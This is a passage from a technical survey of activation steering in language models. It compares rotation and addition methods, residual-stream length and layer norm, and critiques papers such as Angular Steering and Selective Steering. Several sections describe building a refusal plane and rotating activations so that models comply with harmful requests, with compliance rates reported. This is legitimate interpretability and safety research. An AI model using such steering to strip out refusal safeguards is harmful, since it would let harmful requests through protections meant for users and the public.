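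### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a two-step search. The researcher first finds the largest α before the model clearly breaks down, for example because a few tokens take most of the probability or because the output stops depending on the prompt. The researcher then picks the α within that range that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss within a set limit. Raj's procedure has the same structure but uses benchmark accuracy instead of the loss.

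Before generating any text, a researcher can calculate the weight of the original content at the next layer norm by dividing 1 by a token's norm ratio. If the weight is 0.98, suppression of the prompt is unlikely to explain a large drop in quality, and a different direction or layer may help more than a smaller α. If it is 0.5, the original content enters the next layer at half its usual scale, and a smaller α is the first thing to try.

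## Steering by rotation: keeping the residual stream's length fixed

Adding a steering vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream, while rotation methods change only the direction. A recomputed layer norm divides out the length before every block, so length doesn't affect what the next block reads. The developers of rotation methods argue from this that length shouldn't matter, but it still affects how much the later layers can change the stream.

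### The argument for rotation

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) starts from the problem that a steering coefficient is hard to choose when the residual stream's length grows with depth, as it did in all six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested.

These models apply RMSNorm before each attention block and MLP, so an earlier edit to the stream affects the input to these layers only by changing its direction. Vu and Nguyen conclude that researchers should choose an angle, which ranges from 0° to 360°, instead of a coefficient, which has no upper limit.

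They also show that two older methods amount to rotations once a normalization layer has fixed the stream's length. Adding a vector turns the stream towards that vector by less than 180°. Removing the stream's component along a direction turns the stream to 90° from that direction.

### Rotating within a plane

Angular Steering rotates vectors within a two-dimensional plane and leaves everything outside the plane alone. Vu and Nguyen build the plane for refusal as follows:

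1. They run 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions through the model and record the normalized vector of the last token before every attention block and MLP.
2. At each of these points, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, which gives one candidate direction per point.
3. They take the candidate most similar to all the others as the first axis, $b_1$.
4. They find the direction along which the candidates vary most and use the part of it at right angles to $b_1$ as the second axis, $b_2$.

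To steer a vector $h$ to the angle $\theta$, they calculate

$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

where $h_P$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane. The formula replaces this part with one of equal length that points in the chosen direction.

Suppose $h$ is (3, 4, 12) and the plane consists of the first two coordinates. The part in the plane is (3, 4), with length 5, and the whole vector has length 13. Steering to 0° gives (5, 0, 12), and steering to 90° gives (0, 5, 12). Both have length 13.

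An adaptive version rotates only the vectors that already point towards $b_1$, which for refusal are mostly those from harmful prompts.

Although the argument concerns the residual stream, Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized vector just after each norm, before it enters the block. As with a steering vector added after the norm, the edit doesn't change that norm's scale and affects later layers only through the block's output.

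### Behaviour and fluency

Vu and Nguyen moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10°. With the adaptive version, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back, with partial or evasive answers in between. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B. Rotating in a plane of two random directions had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

Accuracy on a set of small benchmarks mostly stayed near its unsteered level, except in Qwen2.5-3B, where it dropped between 160° and 280°. The non-adaptive version made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent over a wide range of angles. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to several features sharing the rotation plane in a small model.

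Tuned addition changed refusal almost as much as rotation did. The two methods had identical scores on all six models under one classifier of harmful answers, and their scores differed by at most two percentage points under another. These results support rotation as an easier method to tune, since it has one bounded angle instead of a coefficient for every layer, but they don't show that it can produce behaviour that addition can't.

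The choice of plane also mattered more than keeping the length fixed. For Qwen2.5-7B, Vu and Nguyen compared two rotations that preserve the vector's length, one in their fixed plane and one in the plane that contains the token's own vector and the refusal direction. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher for less predictable text. The highest perplexity on the circle was 2.7 with the fixed plane and 33.5 with the other, compared with 2.6 without steering.

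### Selective Steering and its claim about length

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, change this method in two ways. They steer only at layers where the average harmful and harmless vectors point in opposite directions along the refusal axis. They also turn each vector *by* a fixed angle, whereas Vu and Nguyen turn it *to* a fixed angle.

They prove that their rotation preserves the vector's length. It leaves the part perpendicular to the plane unchanged and rotates the part inside the plane without changing its length. By Pythagoras, the whole vector keeps its length.

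They also claim to prove that the Angular Steering formula changes length, but the proof is wrong. They show that, for a target angle of 0°, the steered vector generally differs from the original, and conclude that the lengths must differ. But different vectors can have the same length, as when (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12) in the example above. The Angular Steering formula preserves length for the same reason that theirs does.

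This undermines an ablation that Dang and Ngo present as evidence for keeping length fixed. They applied both formulas at the same layers with the same numerical angle. In Qwen2.5-3B, their formula made the model comply with 84.6% of harmful requests, and the Angular Steering formula made it comply with none. But one formula turns vectors by the given angle, and the other turns them to it. If harmful vectors lie at 30° and harmless ones at 210°, turning them by 180° swaps the two groups, while turning them to 180° puts both at the same angle. Dang and Ngo had also chosen the angle that worked best for their own formula. The ablation therefore compares two kinds of rotation, both of which keep length fixed.

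The test of layer selection is more convincing because it uses one formula throughout. In the same model, steering the selected layers produced 84.6% compliance, while steering all layers produced 54.8% and steering the early layers, the late layers or a random half produced none. Across eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, Selective Steering kept perplexity below the paper's threshold of 2.0 at every angle and left benchmark accuracy almost unchanged. Since all the rotations preserve length, the improvement over Angular Steering must come from the choice of layers and the way the vectors turn.

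### Restoring each token's own length

Other methods edit the residual stream and keep its length fixed. Spherical Steering, by You and colleagues (2026), treats the directions a stream can take as points on a sphere. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method compares each activation with a target direction and its opposite. If the activation is close enough to the opposite, the method moves it along the sphere towards the target.

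*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the length fixed by dividing the activation by its length, steering on the unit sphere and multiplying by the original length. It also adjusts the target to each token, because a token unrelated to the concept would otherwise have to rotate a long way. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) justifies steering on a sphere by observing that the lengths of last-token activations cluster tightly at any given layer.

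*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) provides some evidence for these methods, as a spherical update was more effective on harmful prompts than a matched additive update that changed the length. This result is about safety behaviour, and fluency may respond differently.

Rotating the residual stream keeps its length fixed, so under RMSNorm the next scale is the same whether it is frozen or recomputed, and the next block receives the same input. The two runs can differ only afterwards, when the later layers' changed outputs alter the stream's length.

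Rotation still shrinks the prompt's content, however. Adding a perpendicular vector with a relative strength of 1 and recomputing the norm shrinks the original content to 0.707 of its size, and rotating the stream to the direction of that sum shrinks it by the same amount.

### How length survives layer norm

RMSNorm removes the stream's length from what a block reads, but not from the stream itself. In Vu and Nguyen's equations for a transformer block, the block reads the normalized stream and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. What follows is my own deduction from those equations.

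Let $h$ be the stream and $w$ the output that the next block adds to it. If a researcher makes the stream β times as long, the block reads the same normalized vector and writes the same $w$. The new stream is

$$\beta h + w = \beta\left(h + \frac{w}{\beta}\right)$$

The next norm removes the β outside the brackets but not the one inside. The same happens at every later block. Making the stream β times as long therefore has the same effect on the logits as leaving its length alone and dividing everything that later layers write at that position by β. (This ignores the tiny constant in the norm and assumes that the final norm has no learned bias.)

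Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and the next block adds (0, 5). The table shows the normalized vector that the layer after that block reads, scaled to length 1.

| β | Stream after the block | Normalized stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (9, 5) | (0.874, 0.486) |
| 1 | (10, 5) | (0.894, 0.447) |
| 1.2 | (12, 5) | (0.923, 0.385) |

A longer residual stream makes the later layers' contributions relatively smaller. This matters most when many layers remain and they write a lot compared with what is already in the stream. Length has no effect on the next block, and it has no effect at all if the researcher steers after the last block.

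Addition usually lengthens the residual stream, which makes the edited stream harder for later layers to change. Addition and rotation can therefore produce different text even when they point the stream in the same direction.

### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the two effects separately on seven models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each. The four datasets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB) and toxicity (CivilComments).

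For each model and dataset, the steering direction $s$ was the difference of means over 256 positive and 256 negative texts, scaled to length 1. The residual stream was steered at three quarters of the model's depth, at every token position.

They split the stream at each token into its length $r$ and its direction. The direction has a part along $s$ and a remainder along a unit vector $v$ at right angles to $s$. A steered stream can then be written as

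$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right)$$

Here γ is the cosine of the angle between the steered stream and $s$, so it measures how strongly the stream points towards the concept, and β is the norm ratio. Neither letter refers to the gain or bias of a layer norm here. The six methods compared differ in how they set the angle and the length.

| Method | Direction after steering | Length after steering |
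|---|---|---|
| Plain addition (CAA) | Varies by token | Changes |
| Addition, then rescaling (CAA-r) | Same as plain addition | Original |
| Matched addition (CAA-m) | Cosine γ at every token | Changes |
| Rotation to a set angle (S) | Cosine γ at every token | Original |
| Rotation by a set angle (AS) | Turned by the same angle at every token | Original |
| Rotation with scaling (SN) | Cosine γ at every token | β times the original |

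Matched addition chooses a different coefficient for each token. If the cosine before steering is $q$, the coefficient is

$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-q^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - q\right)$$

For methods that can't set the cosine at each token, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the strength that gave the desired cosine on average.

### Where the concept is and how much lengths vary

Aparin and Gaintseva first checked whether the stream's length carries information about the concepts. They trained linear probes, which predict a label from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, on the raw stream, the stream scaled to length 1, and the length alone.

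Scaling the residual stream to length 1 changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2, probes scored 92.0% on the raw stream, 92.5% on the scaled stream and 45.2% on the length alone. Probes on length alone scored between 45.2% and 57.9% throughout, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

So the premise that direction encodes the concept holds for these datasets. But the probes show only where the information is, not whether changing the length affects how later layers use it.

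Residual stream lengths vary more than the sphere picture suggests. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 6% to 9% for the last prompt token in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma. Across all prompt tokens it ranged from 100% to 479%, partly because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an unusually long stream. A rotation method should therefore restore each token's own length instead of giving every token the same length.

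This also makes it more plausible that an outlier caused the puzzling norm ratio Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, although they steered Qwen3 and these measurements come from Qwen2.5.

### Comparing methods that reach the same angle

For each token, matched addition and rotation to a set angle produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. The two methods performed about equally well at small γ. At large γ, keeping the original length did harm, as rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text far more than addition did and lost more accuracy on MMLU, while the effect on the concept was similar on average.

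Rotation gives up the length that matched addition would add. If the stream starts at right angles to $s$, matched addition to a cosine of 0.7 makes the stream $1/\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 1.40, times as long. This addition is the same edit as rotation with β = 1.40.

Plain addition and addition followed by rescaling also differ only in length, yet they gave similar results at most strengths. Rotation by a set angle led to much higher perplexity at strong settings than addition followed by rescaling, although both keep the length. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that both length and the distribution of angles across tokens matter.

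In another test, they kept the length and γ fixed and turned only the remainder $v$ away from its original direction. A turn of 0.2 (about 11 degrees if the unit is radians) raised perplexity by a further 22% or 23% on average. Steering can therefore damage the output by moving the rest of the stream, even when the concept and the length are as intended.

### Lengthening the stream at a fixed angle

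Rotation with scaling gives the clearest test of the effect of length. Aparin and Gaintseva held γ fixed and varied β from 0.9 to 1.2. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its unsteered value, averaged over models, datasets and folds (repeats with different data splits). The second column gives the relative strength of the added vector equivalent to γ, assuming the stream starts at right angles to the steering direction.

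| γ | Equivalent relative strength | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the stream 1.2 times as long lowered perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every fold. The paper reports 70 folds, although seven models, four datasets and two folds would make 56. The 70-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to strong steering, but longer streams also lowered its ratio from 453 to 282.

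The 1.8-fold improvement occurs only where the model has already broken down. A perplexity ratio of 83.5 means that the steered model typically gives the correct next token about one eightieth of its original probability. At γ = 0.3, where the text may still be usable, changing β has little effect. At γ = 0.1, lengthening the stream slightly raised perplexity.

The effect on the concept was much less sensitive to length. At γ = 0.5, the score on the target behaviour rose by 6.7 points with β = 0.9 and by 7.3 points with β = 1.2. The difference was largest at γ = 0.7, where the gain went from 2.3 to 4.8 points. Aparin and Gaintseva call this spread small, which is true in percentage points, but the gain also more than doubled. At the strongest settings, then, length affects the concept as well as fluency.

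### Why a longer stream helps

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the stream's length partly determines how much information a token can represent. Rotating the stream strongly towards one concept without lengthening it leaves less room for everything else the model needs. Lengthening it somewhat would leave more room.

The next block receives the same normalized vector for every β, so this can't be right as an account of what that block reads. At γ = 0.7, the steering direction makes up 49% of that vector's squared length, however long the stream is. Any benefit of the extra length must come from making later layers' outputs smaller relative to the stream. With β = 1.2, their relative size is 1/1.2, or 83%, of what it would otherwise be.

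Lengthening the stream could help by diluting the outputs of later layers, which are probably poor because these layers read a stream unlike any they saw in training. The dilution also weakens useful outputs, which would explain why lengthening helps when the damage is large and slightly hurts at γ = 0.1.

The other possibility is closer to the capacity explanation. At γ = 0.7, rotation shrinks the rest of the stream to 71% of its original size, so later outputs of ordinary size can outweigh the information from the prompt. Lengthening the stream by a factor of 1.2 brings the rest back to 86%, and lengthening it by 1.40, as matched addition does, restores it to full size.

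The experiment can't separate these explanations. If restoring the prompt's content were the only cause of the benefit, the benefit should level off once β reaches $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. The largest β tested, 1.2, gave the best result at both strengths, so the best length could be greater.

Dilution might also explain why rescaling made so little difference to plain addition. Adding a vector of fixed length barely turns a very long stream such as the first token's, whereas a method with a set cosine turns it as far as every other token's. If plain addition does less damage for this reason, later layers write fewer poor outputs, so a longer stream has less to dilute. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test this.

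Two controls would test whether the stream's length affects the logits only through later layers' outputs. If it does, lengthening the stream after the last block should leave the logits unchanged, and so should lengthening it earlier and multiplying every later output by the same β. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth, so their results don't show whether the benefit of length shrinks as fewer layers remain.

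With frozen scales, the next block in the β experiment would read a vector β times as long, which would directly change its attention scores and neuron inputs. Recomputing the scales removes this effect and leaves only the change in the relative size of later outputs.
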